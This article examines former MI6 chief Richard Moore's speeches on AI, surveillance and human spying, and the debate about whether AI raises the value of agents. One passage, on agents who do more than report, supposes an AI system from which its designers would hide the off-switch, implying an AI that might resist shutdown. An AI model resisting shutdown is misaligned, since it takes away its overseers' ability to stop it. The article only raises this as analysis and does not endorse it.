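# Richard Moore, Chief of MI6 2020–2025, on artificial intelligence and human intelligence

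## Richard Moore, MI6 and the work of human spies

Sir Richard Moore led MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, from October 2020 to the end of September 2025. MI6 works by persuading foreigners who have access to secrets to pass them on. While Moore was chief, AI that can read, summarise and write came into use, and the spread of cameras and databases made it harder for spies to travel unnoticed. He talked about both in public, far more freely than earlier chiefs had. He held that AI would make human spies more valuable, but that MI6 would have to change how it worked with them.

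Moore joined MI6 in 1987, according to the government's 2020 notice, *Appointment of the new Chief of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6)*. His official biography, *Chief of the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS)*, lists postings in Vietnam, Turkey, Pakistan and Malaysia, then two posts as a director between 2008 and 2012. He later worked openly as a diplomat, as ambassador to Turkey from January 2014 to December 2017 and as director general for political affairs at the Foreign Office from April 2018 to August 2020. He also served as deputy national security adviser. After returning to MI6 as Chief, he still called himself "a case officer by background", meaning someone who recruits and works with agents, in the Aspen Security Forum's *Fireside Chat with Richard Moore* (2022). His term ended on 30 September 2025, and Blaise Metreweli, until then MI6's head of technology, succeeded him.

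### What MI6 does

Three agencies do most of Britain's secret intelligence work. MI6 collects intelligence abroad, MI5 deals with threats inside the country, and GCHQ monitors communications such as phone calls and emails. The Intelligence Services Act 1994 defines MI6's function as obtaining and providing information about "the actions or intentions of people outside the UK". MI6's *What we do* lists the grounds on which it may do this: national security, the country's economic well-being, and the prevention or detection of serious crime.

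A satellite can photograph tanks near a border, but only a handful of people may know whether their commander intends to cross it. MI6 looks for a source among them, checks what that person reports and passes it to the government. Moore said at Aspen that MI6, unlike the CIA, has "no analytical function", so the broad judgements about where a country is heading come from elsewhere in government.

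The Foreign Secretary appoints the Chief, who controls MI6's operations, answers to the Foreign Secretary and also reports to the Prime Minister every year. Inside the service the Chief is called "C" because the first Chief, Mansfield Cumming, signed his letters that way, as Fleming explains in *MI6 chief calls for espionage 4.0*. The Chief is the only serving member of MI6 whom the government officially names. Much of the public's first-hand information about MI6 and AI therefore comes from the Chief.

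### How an agent relationship works

An intelligence officer is an employee of the service, while an agent is a person with access to secrets who agrees to help it, usually while holding an ordinary job elsewhere. Films often confuse the two. An AI "agent" is different from both, as it is a program that carries out tasks by itself. Intelligence services call what they learn through people human intelligence, or HUMINT.

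The work begins with a search for people who have access to secrets. The Washington Examiner's *A spy story and why British politicians need to respect MI5 officers* describes a hypothetical case in which MI6 officers in Vienna learn that a mid-ranking officer of the SVR, Russia's civilian foreign intelligence service, is about to travel from Moscow. They might have heard of him from another agent or through open-source intelligence, which draws on material anyone can lawfully obtain, such as websites, social media and commercial satellite images. Or they might have searched bulk data, which are large datasets, such as travel records, in which most entries concern people of no intelligence interest. Software that sifts such data quickly can help MI6 find the few people worth a closer look, but also help Moscow guess which of its own officials MI6 will look at.

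A potential source's access is worth little if he won't talk, or if his own service has sent him to feed MI6 lies. Officers therefore assess what documents he sees, what he resents and what he fears before they commit themselves. German intelligence badly misjudged a source in Lisbon in 1944, and Moore told the story in Prague in *Speech by Sir Richard Moore, head of SIS, 19 July 2023*. A woman whom MI6 codenamed ECCLESIASTIC had penetrated the Abwehr, the German military intelligence service, and she helped to fool the German high command by photographing a supposedly Top Secret British document. Moore said in the same speech that MI6 officers now use AI to supplement their judgement of how people might act. However, a target who expects such scrutiny can make his online activity misleading.

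Then somebody has to approach him, usually under cover, a false or partial identity that hides an officer's real employer and purpose. MI5's *How Spies Operate* describes the main kinds. Official cover is a post such as diplomat or trade delegate. Under non-official cover, an officer poses as a business person, student or journalist. Officers in the deepest cover have false names and nationalities, and no diplomatic immunity if caught. An MI6 officer interviewed in the BBC's *What are spies really like?* said that he and his colleagues tailor each approach to the person, and that the first meeting with a contact inside a terrorist group is nerve-racking. Large language models are AI systems, trained on large amounts of text, that can summarise, answer questions and write. They can give an officer a feel for how a target talks. But the BBC's *MI6 must adapt to new technology to survive, says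 spy chief* reported in 2021 that facial recognition and biometric records had made false identities much harder to sustain in hostile countries.

Recruitment happens when the person knowingly agrees to help. The officer in the BBC interview mentioned disillusionment with al-Qaeda's violence, a wish to live in Britain, and money as possible motives. In his farewell address, *Speech by Sir Richard Moore, Chief of SIS, 19 September 2025*, Moore said that many of MI6's best agents had volunteered. AI helps least at the moment of agreement. As convincing fakes become cheaper to make, a target also has more reason to doubt that the stranger really works for MI6.

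After that the officer runs the agent, often for years. MI5's *Covert Human Intelligence Sources* describes how the two agree a plan for getting the information, talk frankly about what the agent can and cannot manage, meet securely, and settle on other ways to make contact when they can't meet. MI5 does this under a law covering agents in Britain, but an MI6 officer abroad faces the same practical problems. The relationship can become very close. Engelsberg Ideas' *The art of agent-running* relates how Jerry O'Shea, a former senior intelligence officer, prayed with an agent whose country did not allow religion. Unlike an intercepted email, an agent can also answer follow-up questions. Surveillance does the most damage at this stage because every meeting is a chance to be seen. In a joint interview with Moore, William Burns, then director of the CIA, spoke of "smart cities" and of biometric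 data used against his officers (CIA, 2024).

MI6 protects its agents from the first contact and continues after they stop spying. Generations of its officers helped to look after ECCLESIASTIC in her retirement, and Moore had her ashes brought home after she died at just over 100. MI6 also promises never to confirm an agent's name. Stored data makes that secrecy harder to maintain, because a hostile service can use new software to search years of old records and find a meeting that nobody noticed at the time.

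### What Alex Younger had already said

Moore's predecessor, Alex Younger, had studied computer science at the University of St Andrews. He returned there on 3 December 2018 to give a speech, which the government published as *MI6 'C' speech on fourth generation espionage*. He said the earlier generations of espionage had dealt with the world wars, the Cold War, and then threats that cross borders, such as terrorism. The fourth had to deal with "hybrid" threats, in which states combine cyber attacks, disinformation and disguised military force but stop short of open war.

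Younger wanted MI6 to combine its traditional human skills with faster innovation and new partnerships. He illustrated the change with his first job, in the 1990s, when he sat alone with a blank sheet of paper and had to work out how to penetrate a group intent on genocide in the Balkans. By 2018, agent recruiters worked in teams with data scientists, linguists and engineers, and cyber was MI6's fastest-growing directorate. MI6 had also begun to work with outside technology companies through the National Security Strategic Investment Fund (NSSIF), which the British government uses to back firms whose products have both commercial and security uses. Younger thought MI6 now had to take covert action to change what an adversary did, as well as find out secrets.

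"I do not expect our human intelligence role will ever change fundamentally," he said, because Britain would always need to understand the motives and intentions of people in other countries. He said human intelligence would become more important in an era of AI, since the world was becoming more complex. But he also warned that the data age posed a "potentially existential challenge" to the traditional methods of a secret service. He had seen an example that same year, when bulk data and modern analytics contributed, he said, to the embarrassment of Russian military intelligence after its officers used a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury.

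Those two predictions are compatible but need separate evidence, because the first is about how much a government wants secrets that only a person can supply, and the second is about whether MI6 can still get them without exposing its officers and agents. Younger gave a reason for the first, but for the second he mostly offered determination, saying that MI6 had "to innovate faster" than its opponents. He could be right about the demand for agents even if MI6 lost the ability to run them. Moore inherited both issues when he took over from Younger as chief.

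### Moore's public statements, 2021–2025

- **April 2021.** Moore spoke to Times Radio, the first broadcast interview by a serving chief, as the intelligence historian Dan Lomas notes in RUSI's *‘More Open to Stay Secret’* (2021).
- **30 November 2021, London.** In his first public speech, at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, Moore described spying under digital surveillance and argued that MI6 must become "more open to stay secret"; a podcast interview with The Economist followed.
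- **21 July 2022, Aspen, Colorado.** His first public interview outside Britain dealt mainly with Ukraine and China, with a short defence of human spying in an age of facial recognition.
- **19 July 2023, Prague.** Moore set out at length his argument that AI raises the value of human agents, and invited Russians to work with MI6.
- **7 September 2024, London.** The *Financial Times* carried a joint article, Burns and Moore's *Intelligence partnership helps the US and UK stay ahead* (2024), and the two men appeared on stage together at the newspaper's festival.
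- **29 November 2024, Paris.** The *Speech by Sir Richard Moore, Chief of SIS, 29 November 2024* celebrated co-operation with the DGSE, the French foreign intelligence service, and disclosed in passing that the two services had shared their AI strategies.
- **19 September 2025, Istanbul.** In his farewell Moore launched Silent Courier, a portal on the dark web (a part of the internet that hides its users' identities) through which volunteers can contact MI6.

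### How to read a spy chief's speech

In 2010 John Sawers gave the first public speech by a head of MI6. In the speech, reprinted by Pro Rhetoric as *What value do we get from secrecy*, he said that debate about MI6 was poorly informed, partly because the service had guarded its secrets so closely. Younger gave only two public speeches in his first four years as chief.

When Roula Khalaf, the editor of the *Financial Times*, asked Moore on stage in 2024 why he had agreed to appear, he said that an intelligence service has to "earn your license to operate in a democracy" by giving people some sense of its work. He also called it "a great way of attracting talent", and when Khalaf asked whether this was a recruitment drive, he happily agreed that it was. He also wanted to show off MI6's partnership with the CIA.

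Moore hoped to recruit agents as well as staff. At Aspen he said he hoped Russian officials would reflect on what they were seeing in Ukraine, and when the interviewer remarked that this sounded like a pitch, he replied, "Our door is always open." He also wanted help from technology firms. These aims affect how much weight his words can carry. A passage about the lifelong bond between officer and agent may be sincere, but it also advertises MI6 to someone in Moscow who is deciding whether to trust the service with his life. A chief who privately feared that surveillance had made agents impossible to protect could hardly say so publicly while asking for volunteers. Moore knew he was an interested party, and told the Aspen audience that one would expect a former case officer to believe in human intelligence.

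Lomas supports the practice, but he notes in Engelsberg Ideas' *The spies make their case* that Parliament's intelligence committee has warned the agencies against going "too far" in their media work, and that some critics see the appearances as lobbying over policy. He calls the lobbying charge misguided and points out that the heads of agencies can draw attention to threats in a way that others can't. He may well be right, but a speech can draw attention to a threat and still be one-sided.

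The official texts are the best record of what Moore said, though even they contain slips. In Istanbul, for example, he said he had given his first speech at the Royal United Services Institute, when he had given it at a different London think tank. His omissions are a harder problem. Moore said on stage in 2024 that the two chiefs could not go into much detail "by definition", so when he mentioned a use of AI he gave no error rates, failures or names of systems. The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) is a useful comparison. The committee's members regularly see highly classified material, and their publications, unlike Moore's speeches, have asterisks wherever something had to be cut, so readers can see the gaps. But the committee could not always check on the public's behalf. It reported that shortages of resources and disputes over its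 governance had at times left it unable to perform its statutory functions.

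## The 2021 London speech on spying under digital surveillance

Moore gave his first public speech as Chief on 30 November 2021 at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank. Much of it concerned China, Russia, Iran and international terrorism, which he called the "Big Four". He then discussed how MI6 could keep running secret agents when nearly everything people do leaves a digital record. He said the service must become "more open to stay secret", above all by asking technology companies for help.

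The wording changed between the extracts journalists received in advance and the speech itself. In the extract the BBC printed, Moore said MI6 couldn't hope to replicate the global technology industry, "so we must tap into it". In the accounts HSToday and Silicon UK's *MI6 Boss Calls For Greater Co-operation With Tech Sector* gave afterwards, he said MI6 could not match the industry's scale and resources and shouldn't try, adding, "Instead we should seek their help." The later version is humbler, and it suited a speaker trying to win over engineers who had never thought of working with spies.

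### Why MI6 could not do it alone

Moore began by saying that Britain's adversaries were "pouring money and ambition" into AI, quantum computing and synthetic biology because they knew that mastering these would give them leverage. He added that the world might see more technological progress in the next ten years than in the last century.

Moore said the people MI6 wants to know about "have online lives", so its officers can learn a good deal about them from data. But officers and agents leave traces too, and they have to work in places where the authorities use Chinese-made surveillance equipment. He concluded that "there is no longer such a thing as an analogue intelligence operation". Even two people who meet in a park to talk, without using a computer, have walked past cameras and paid for their journeys.

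MI6 therefore needed data, tools for handling it and people who could "turn complex data into human insight". It had usually built its own technology, from secret inks in its early days to secure speech equipment in the Second World War. Moore told BBC radio that morning that the "boffins behind the wire-type model" no longer worked, LBC's *MI6 chief* (2021) reported. MI6 would have to share some of its problems with outsiders to keep its agents and methods secret.

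The argument depends mostly on the part about surveillance. A rival's spending on synthetic biology has little bearing on whether an officer can meet an agent unseen, though it may matter a great deal to Britain. It is also hard to dispute that one intelligence service can't compete with the world's technology companies. That is a good reason to buy general tools, such as software for searching data, but a weaker reason to think companies can supply the specialised equipment that keeps an agent alive, since few of their other customers need it.

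Moore did not think better technology would replace agents. According to Computer Weekly's *MI6 will ‘open up’ to tech firms to innovate faster than adversaries*, he said that real people make the critical decisions even in a digital world, and that MI6 has to understand their motives and plans. But his answer to an interviewer a few hours earlier, about the Taliban's capture of Kabul that August, shows that agents can't warn of an outcome that the leaders themselves don't foresee. In BBC's *MI6 boss warns of China 'debt traps and data traps'*, he admits that the assessment of the Taliban's speed was "clearly wrong". He said MI6 could have recruited the group's entire leadership and still not have predicted the city's fall "because the Taliban didn't".

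### How an officer loses a second name

In the published passages of the speech, Moore did not explain how surveillance exposes an officer. The BBC's report cited biometric data, which are body measurements such as fingerprints and the shape of a face.

Suppose a woman of 22 visits a country as a student, under her own name, and the border police photograph her and take her fingerprints. Ten years later she works for MI6 and returns as a business consultant, with a passport in a different name. The passport has her own photograph in it, so a guard who compares it with her face sees nothing wrong.

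A computer can also check her face and fingerprints against those of everyone who has entered the country before, and so find the student with the other name. However good her passport is, it can't help her, because her face and fingerprints are the same under both names.

Face matching alone would produce some false matches. If the software wrongly matched one pair of strangers in a million, a search through 50 million stored faces would produce about 50. Counter-intelligence officers could investigate those people one by one, and fingerprints would rule most of them out. Online history would also help, since the student has old classmates and holiday photographs under her real name, while the consultant may have no online history beyond the last few years. Even if the police bought the software after she had gone home, they could run it on their old records and then look for the people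 she met.

This is worst for officers who travel under false names. An officer who works from an embassy under her real name has no false identity to expose, though the host country may well watch her. An agent normally lives in his own country under his own name, and is in more danger from a recording of a meeting than from a fingerprint match at the border.

People who know the work tend to describe it as harder rather than impossible. The Strand Group (2020), which holds public events at King's College London, published a discussion with David Omand, a former director of GCHQ. The answer there was that some traditional methods of human intelligence had become much harder to use in a digital world: "it's more expensive; it takes longer". If that is right, MI6 can still run agents but has to choose them more carefully, because each one takes more time and money.

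More recent statements fit this view. In his farewell speech in Istanbul in September 2025, Moore described the change over his career as "from an analogue world of multiple passports to now ubiquitous surveillance". Yet three months later his successor, Metreweli (2025), in *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 15 December 2025*, said that most of MI6's work happened many miles from its headquarters, "undercover, recruiting and running agents". Speaking in Tennessee in February 2026, after he had retired, Moore still described MI6 as a human intelligence service at its core, according to Vanderbilt University's *Sir Richard Moore on Alliances, Intelligence* (2026). It would be surprising if either of them had said publicly that undercover work was no longer possible. Their statements are decent evidence that MI6 still does it, but they don't show how many officers it has had to keep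 at home or how many agents it has lost.

### Data traps and exported cameras

Moore's best-known phrase of the day, "data traps", comes from the radio interview. In the speech he warned other countries about "debt traps, data exposure and vulnerability to political coercion". On the radio he said that a country that lets another gain access to critical data about its society will lose control of the data, and that "over time that will erode your sovereignty". He compared this to debt traps, saying China had gained the use of ports, which might serve as naval bases, from countries that could not repay their loans.

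Moore also described China's repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, then said China was exporting "technologies of control and surveillance" to other governments. He said MI6 had to be able to operate undetected "everywhere within the worldwide surveillance web".

A data trap and an exported camera system can involve the same equipment, but they threaten different people. Suppose a city buys cameras and face-recognition software from a Chinese company. China may be able to see the recordings if the company stores them or maintains the system remotely, which is the loss of sovereignty Moore had in mind, but it may get nothing if the city keeps everything on its own computers. An MI6 officer working there is at risk in both cases, because the local police can now recognise her. Moore's warning about Beijing's reach therefore depends on who runs each system, and he offered no evidence on how often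 China gets the data. His point about his own officers holds wherever a government uses such equipment competently, regardless of which country made it.

### The investment fund and the engineers

The main remedy Moore named was NSSIF, the government's technology investment fund. "Unlike Q in the Bond movies, we cannot do it all in-house," he said. According to Computer Weekly, the government announced the fund in 2017 with an initial £85 million and modelled it on In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture capital fund. Moore said in 2024 that Britain had copied the American idea.

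NSSIF buys shares in young companies and invests in private venture funds. It also pays for research contracts in which companies test and adapt their products with government users, as the British Business Bank's *National Security Strategic Investment Fund* explains. The contracts probably matter most to an intelligence officer. A company that sells its software openly can also sell it to MI6's opponents, or at least to their suppliers, so owning a few shares gives MI6 no lasting advantage. MI6 might gain one by having the product adapted to its own data and problems.

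In 2021 the fund had twelve priority areas, some of which closely matched what Moore was describing. Computer Weekly's list included technology for locating or hiding identifying information about people, technology for moving data without detection, and tools to "measure and infer human behaviour at scale". By then the fund had backed Element, which makes a secure messaging service, and Hazy, which creates synthetic data, meaning artificial records with the same statistical patterns as real ones but without the sensitive details. Such data would suit a secretive customer because a company could test its software without seeing real records.

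NSSIF's investments have been small. The junior technology minister Kanishka Narayan (2025), in *National Security Strategic Investment Fund*, told Parliament that NSSIF had committed £14.9 million for investments in the financial year 2024–25. Narayan (2026), in *National Security Strategic Investment Fund*, put its direct purchases of shares that year at £8.6 million, which excludes money placed in venture funds. He said the fund tends to take minority stakes and let other investors lead. But in December 2025 Narayan said the government had awarded NSSIF up to £330 million for the four financial years from 2026–27. That is an average of up to £82.5 million a year, more than five times what the fund committed in 2024–25.

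NSSIF recently invested in Refute, a London company that uses AI to detect disinformation campaigns. NSSIF's *Refute raises £5 million seed round to advance AI‑powered counter‑disinformation capabilities* lists the fund as one of five investors, led by Amadeus Capital Partners, and Tech.eu's *Refute raises £5M seed round to address disinformation threats* (2026) dates the deal to February 2026. NSSIF's *Sitemap* also lists a case study on using AI to map global supply chains, and news of a $2.1 million funding round for Mutable Tactics, which works on drones that co-ordinate with one another. This work may be useful to the government, but none of it obviously helps an officer to cross a border. NSSIF invests on behalf of the whole national security and defence community, so its accounts can't show what MI6 itself has gained.

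MI6 also works with HMGCC, a government engineering centre that builds equipment for national security. In Istanbul, Moore said that MI6 did much of its work on forming technology partnerships jointly with HMGCC. He praised HMGCC's "co-creation centre" in Milton Keynes, where outside specialists join its engineers on difficult security problems. This arrangement is closer to what he proposed in 2021 than buying shares is, because the outsiders work on the problem itself.

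Moore inherited the policy of working with technology innovators, and he mostly added publicity and a clearer explanation of why MI6 needed it. Alex Younger had told students in 2018 that MI6 was "for the first time" pursuing "a completely different type of partnership" with such innovators, as the World Economic Forum (2018) reported. NSSIF was already three years old when Moore told his London audience, "I cannot stress enough what a sea-change this is".

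In Istanbul, Moore reviewed his five years as Chief and said that nowhere had MI6 needed to change faster than in technology, and that he believed in greater openness "even more strongly" than before. He gave figures for staffing, saying that 40% of employees were women and just under 10% of officers came from ethnic minorities. He gave no figures for technology, and did not say how many outside products MI6 had adopted, how long that took or whether any had kept an officer from being identified. Narayan's answers to Parliament come from the government but not from MI6, and they cover only funding.

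### How open MI6 became

Moore used "open" to mean that MI6 would share problems with companies, recruit from a wider range of people, and have its Chief speak in public. He said his speeches helped to hold MI6 "to account within a democracy", according to ThePrint's *UK's MI6 to be 'more open to stay secret'*. His argument about technology supports working with companies well and wider recruitment fairly well, since MI6 needs engineers. It does little to support public speeches, because MI6 could work with many companies without its Chief speaking in public.

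Working with companies also increases the risk of leaks, as the BBC noted in its report, because more people know sensitive information, however thoroughly MI6 vets its partners. Even a description of a problem can reveal to an opponent what MI6 is unable to do. Moore wanted faster vetting for recruits with technical skills, which would help MI6 compete for them but leave less time to identify unsuitable ones. Greater openness can protect secrets only if MI6 can explain what it needs without revealing who it is for.

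Dan Lomas welcomed the speech in his RUSI commentary a week later and wanted more like it. He cited a YouGov poll in which 58% of people had a great deal of trust or some trust in the intelligence agencies, while 16% had not much and 7% had none. But he noted that Britons know little about what the agencies do, and rarely read their websites or the reports of Parliament's intelligence committee. Most people seem to have trusted the agencies without knowing much about them, so the poll is poor evidence that openness produces trust. Lomas argues more convincingly that a Chief in the headlines reaches people who would never visit an official website. Publicity can also go badly, as when a recruitment site for "geeks" drew a viral video whose maker asked, "Which boomer signed off on this?"

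Lomas agreed with Moore that some things must stay secret, above all the names of agents, which Moore said "will go with us to our graves". NSSIF publishes details of many, but not all, of the companies it invests in.

Silent Courier is the clearest example of MI6 using openness to protect secrecy. Moore publicly advertised the dark-web portal in Istanbul so that volunteers could use it unnoticed. He appealed first to Russians, then to anyone with sensitive information about terrorism or hostile intelligence activity. The portal avoids part of the problem he had described in 2021, because an officer no longer has to cross a border under a false name to make first contact. But Russian counter-intelligence officers can also read the advertisement and send in false volunteers, so MI6 still has to work out who is really writing.

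## The 2023 Prague speech on AI and the value of human agents

Moore gave his second public speech as Chief on 19 July 2023, at the British ambassador's residence in Prague. Almost 55 years earlier, Soviet tanks had crushed the reforms of the Prague Spring, and some Russians were so disgusted that they began working with MI6. Moore invited Russians appalled by the war in Ukraine to do the same. He talked mostly about that war, Russian mercenaries in Africa, and China. He turned to AI only towards the end, when he asked whether it would put services like his out of business and answered that "the opposite is likely to be true".

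Moore gave four reasons why human agents remain valuable. AI makes open information easier to find, so the secrets it can't reach become more valuable. It also makes fakes easier to make, so governments will put more value on reporting that someone has checked. Besides reporting, agents can follow instructions, identify questions nobody had thought to ask, and sometimes influence decisions. Finally, people will continue to confide in other people.

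Journalists who had extracts in advance made Moore sound more certain than he was. The Independent's *MI6 intelligence chief says AI won’t replace the need for human spies* reported him as saying that AI would "never" replace that need. TechCentral's agency story, *MI6 chief says human intelligence, not AI, is future of spying* (2023), began by claiming that AI would never replace human influence in preventing terrorist attacks. Moore did not say that in the official text, where he mentioned terrorist groups only as places where an agent might sway a decision.

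The headlines also left out his main concession, that AI might "overtake some aspects of human cognition" and that digital tools might come to understand human behaviour better than humans can. He then corrected "understand" to "predict". The correction protects his claim about human bonds, but a tool that predicts people well could change recruitment without understanding them.

### Secrets that AI can't reach

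Moore compared AI to a trawler working "the ocean of open source", and MI6 to an angler using "a well-cast fly" to catch the secrets beyond the trawler's nets. But AI is getting better at working out secrets from open sources. An agent in a shipyard, for example, might count the submarines under construction. If AI can work out the number from satellite images, job advertisements and suppliers' accounts, his report loses most of its value, even though the number is still officially secret.

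Something like this has already happened with satellite images. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, an article in the CIA's journal, Mulligan (2026) notes that only countries capable of spaceflight once had good ones. Now many are free online, and anyone can order commercial images that show details about 30 centimetres across. Thomas Mulligan is a former CIA case officer and a researcher at RAND, an American research organisation.

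When open information is easy to get, a report from an agent who knows what an admiral plans to do with his submarines becomes more valuable, because a government that can count the submarines will want to know what they are for. Moore's argument therefore works much better for intentions than for things that can be counted. Even then, an agent can report an intention only if somebody has formed one, as MI6 had found with the fall of Kabul.

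Mulligan gives a better version of the argument, based on competition. If AI gives every government good satellite and communications intelligence, none gains much of an advantage from it, and each needs something its rivals lack. He compares this to betting on horses. In the 1980s, gamblers with statistical models made fortunes from rivals who relied on instinct. Now every serious gambler has a model, the odds already reflect what the models find, and instinct again makes the difference. The argument works even if agents are no better than AI, but it assumes that rivals have roughly equal technology. A country with much better AI than its opponents could still win with that alone.

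### Reporting that someone has checked

Moore said that accurate reporting from "human agents and technical operations" would become more valuable in a world "awash with disinformation and fakery". Because he included technical operations, his argument supports intercepting messages as much as recruiting people.

Mulligan explains why AI might make agents in particular more valuable. If a country used AI to produce ten fake phone calls for every real one worth hearing, eavesdroppers could record them all without knowing which to believe. An agent might know that a certain call took place, even without knowing what was said, and combining the two sources would give MI6 usable intelligence.

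However, agents can lie too, and AI helps them do it. Mulligan thinks some may already be using it. An agent who has lost his access could give his old reports and his colleagues' names to a language model on his own computer, and receive plausible new "intelligence" to sell. A stranger with a suitable job title could use the model to invent a backstory. Fabricators usually needed an intelligence service's help to produce convincing documents or photographs, but now they can make them alone.

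AI therefore makes checked reports more valuable, but it also makes reports harder to check, which Moore didn't mention. MI6's best defence is to test an agent over time. Its officers can ask him about things they already know, compare his answers with intercepts he has never seen, and watch over several years whether events confirm what he said. Although a language model can make a story agree with everything its user knows, it can't reliably make it agree with facts he doesn't have. This defence is much weaker when a new volunteer brings an urgent warning.

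Software may help with the checking. Mulligan cites Yuan and colleagues (2025), whose AI model told liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory by analysing facial movements, gaze and head position. He expects it to do worse in the field. Even if it were 98% accurate with both liars and honest people, and 10 agents in 500 were lying, it would flag about 10 liars and about 10 honest agents. A flag would therefore justify further questions but would be a poor reason to drop an agent.

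### Agents who do more than report

Moore said that agents are "never just passive collectors". An agent can ask a minister to explain a remark that a hidden microphone would only record. MI6 can also ask the agent to find out something specific before the next meeting.

Software may become good at some of this. *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, predicts that AI will help officers refine their questions while an agent is still reporting. But a program that generates an excellent question still can't sit in on the minister's meetings. The agent can because of his job, which is also why his colleagues listen to him.

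Moore then weakened his own case by saying, in one sentence, that human intelligence would "increasingly be defined as those things that machines cannot do" and that the frontiers of machine capability would advance "with startling speed". If both are true, what counts as human intelligence will keep shrinking. The definition is also odd, because a secret document photographed by an agent is human intelligence even though a machine can take photographs.

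Human intelligence is better defined by its source, people with access to secrets. By that definition, it would shrink only if people lost that access, for instance because governments let AI systems make decisions that no official fully understood. Mulligan accepts that human intelligence as a whole would be worth less in that case, but he thinks the few remaining agents could matter a great deal. One of his examples is the "off-switch" for a dangerous AI system, which its designers would want to hide from the AI and might therefore entrust only to people.

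### Why an agent would trust MI6

Moore said there would always be an "extraordinary bond that allows one person genuinely to confide in another". SCSP quotes the line approvingly and says that no algorithm can build the trust needed to persuade someone to betray a country. But it describes AI systems that could talk with hundreds of possible recruits at once, never forget a detail, and keep up friendly small talk for months until they won a person's trust.

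SCSP had a language model write a story set in 2028, in which a system called MARA finds a foreign government researcher who has been posting anonymously about his ethical doubts. It chats with him on a technical message board for about a week. Once he offers a secure way to stay in touch, a human officer takes over and meets him under cover as a corporate recruiter. SCSP drew on workshops with former intelligence officers and people from AI companies, so the story is informed guesswork rather than a test. It is still awkward for Moore, because people who agree with him about trust expect a machine to build so much of it.

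A better defence of MI6 is that an agent needs protection as well as someone to talk to. Before he copies a document, he wants to know who will help his family if he is caught and who will keep his name secret after his officer retires. A chatbot cannot promise either by itself. Moore told the Prague audience that MI6's loyalty to its agents was lifelong, and its care for the wartime agent ECCLESIASTIC until she died at 100 is good evidence that it can keep such a promise.

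This argument is a stronger defence of MI6 as an institution than of the bond between officer and agent. MI6 could keep all its promises even if software did most of the talking, though a human officer would still help to convince the agent that the promises were real. SCSP warns that an agent who discovered he had risked his life for a machine might feel betrayed and stop co-operating. Mulligan argues that as AI gets better at tailoring messages to each person, it becomes rational to trust messages less unless they are delivered face to face. However, surveillance poses the greatest danger to face-to-face meetings.

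Loyalty also has limits, because a service that promises never to abandon an agent still can't guarantee that nobody will find him. The Cipher Brief's *The enduring value of HUMINT in countering Russia and China* recounts how the Chinese authorities methodically found and killed CIA agents in the early 2010s.

### Predicting and persuading people

After leaving office, Moore told Freedman and Freedman (2026), in *How MI6 works*, that the core task of getting close to people and persuading them to help "has not changed at all". He said AI helps most in the search for agents, where it is the latest of many technologies and lets officers "kiss fewer frogs" than they did when they kept notes on paper cards.

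That claim is about finding candidates, and better prediction should help with that. But predicting that an official will spy is much harder than predicting that he resents his boss. Very few people ever spy, so there are few cases to learn from, and many resentful officials stay loyal. An AI tool could forecast everyday behaviour better than experienced officers and still be poor at predicting who will spy.

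Persuasion is more central to the job. Mulligan disputes that it is a uniquely human skill, and says the leading AI models already rival people at it in "specific, bounded settings". He suggests that officers consult a secure language model as they would a colleague in the next room. Given a target's social media posts and the cables about him, it could suggest what to say, which objections to expect, where to meet and what to wear. He told Defense One (2026) that AI might have a more permanent role in helping spies write better-sounding messages.

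Success in a bounded setting is relevant mainly to the first message, when the target only has to reply. Agreeing to spy is a much bigger step, because he could be killed for it and has to keep agreeing for years. Online fraud is a closer comparison, since the victim doesn't know who is really writing and may lose a lot. SCSP cites a 2025 survey by the security company McAfee in which more than one in three people knew someone who had been approached by a chatbot posing as a person in a scam. The figure counts approaches rather than successes, so it is weak evidence of how many people would trust such a stranger. But it suggests that a real MI6 officer who writes to someone online now competes with many fakes.

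### What MI6 was already doing with AI

Moore disclosed two ways MI6 officers used AI. They used it to "augment – but not replace" their own judgement about how people might act. They also used it alongside bulk data to trace and interrupt arms supplies on their way to Russia. The Associated Press led with the arms supplies in its report after the speech, *British spies using AI to disrupt flow of weapons to Russia* (Lawless, 2023).

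Moore didn't explain how the AI worked, but arms supplies are a sensible target for such tools. A shipment usually leaves customs forms, company registrations and records of ship movements, nearly all mixed in with records of innocent trade. Software could pick out a small firm that suddenly began buying aircraft parts, and an agent inside the firm might identify the real customer. Moore gave no figures for shipments stopped, so the disclosure is evidence that MI6 used AI for this, but not of how much it helped.

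He also expected ministers to ask MI6 more often how hostile states were using AI in "damaging, reckless and unethical ways". Anne McElvoy of Politico questioned him after the speech, according to MI6 (officially SIS). According to a machine-made summary of the session, BriefRead's *POLITICO Interview with Richard Moore, Head of MI6*, he treated adversaries' reckless AI development as more important than AI's help in sifting data.

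Officers who spy on AI projects need to recognise an AI secret when they hear one, and Mulligan doubts that many would. If a contact mentions extreme ultraviolet lithography, a technique for making advanced chips, an untrained officer may not realise that it is worth reporting. Mulligan wants every CIA case officer to have basic training in AI. He also thinks some AI specialists would make unusual recruits, because they worry more about AI endangering humanity than about which country is ahead. An appeal to help the West beat China might not persuade them.

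### China, the race and global coordination

Moore said that China "benefits from sheer scale", because AI "in its current form" needs enormous amounts of data and the Chinese authorities care little about privacy. He accused China of "hoovering up" other countries' data to add to its own, and said that when it sold Covid vaccines it often made buyers share their vaccination data. Such records might help to expose a false identity, but they are probably of little use for training a model to write or reason. Data that helps China catch spies therefore does not necessarily give it an advantage in AI generally.

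He cited Britain's people, values, technology and partnerships, and the free exchange of ideas, as counterweights. These are good reasons to expect inventions, but they help less with surveillance, where an authoritarian government can order companies to hand over what they know.

Just before comparing the two countries, he said that MI6 and its allies intended to win "the race to master the ethical and safe use of AI". Just afterwards he hoped for "agreement on global coordination", which he said the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was leading efforts to reach. Whether these aims are compatible depends on what the countries are racing for. Britain can publish a better way to test whether an AI system is safe, and loses little if China adopts it. But if MI6 finds a better way to pick out foreign spies from travel records, it will keep it secret. Fear that a rival is about to find one too could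 also tempt MI6 to use the system before testing it properly.

Intelligence services keep much of their work with AI secret. A government could still negotiate limits on the most dangerous uses while its spies competed over tools, provided the limits didn't require them to reveal those tools. MI6 might even make an agreement easier to reach, by finding out whether the other side was keeping to it. But its reporting could also make ministers less willing to accept limits if it showed that China was ahead.

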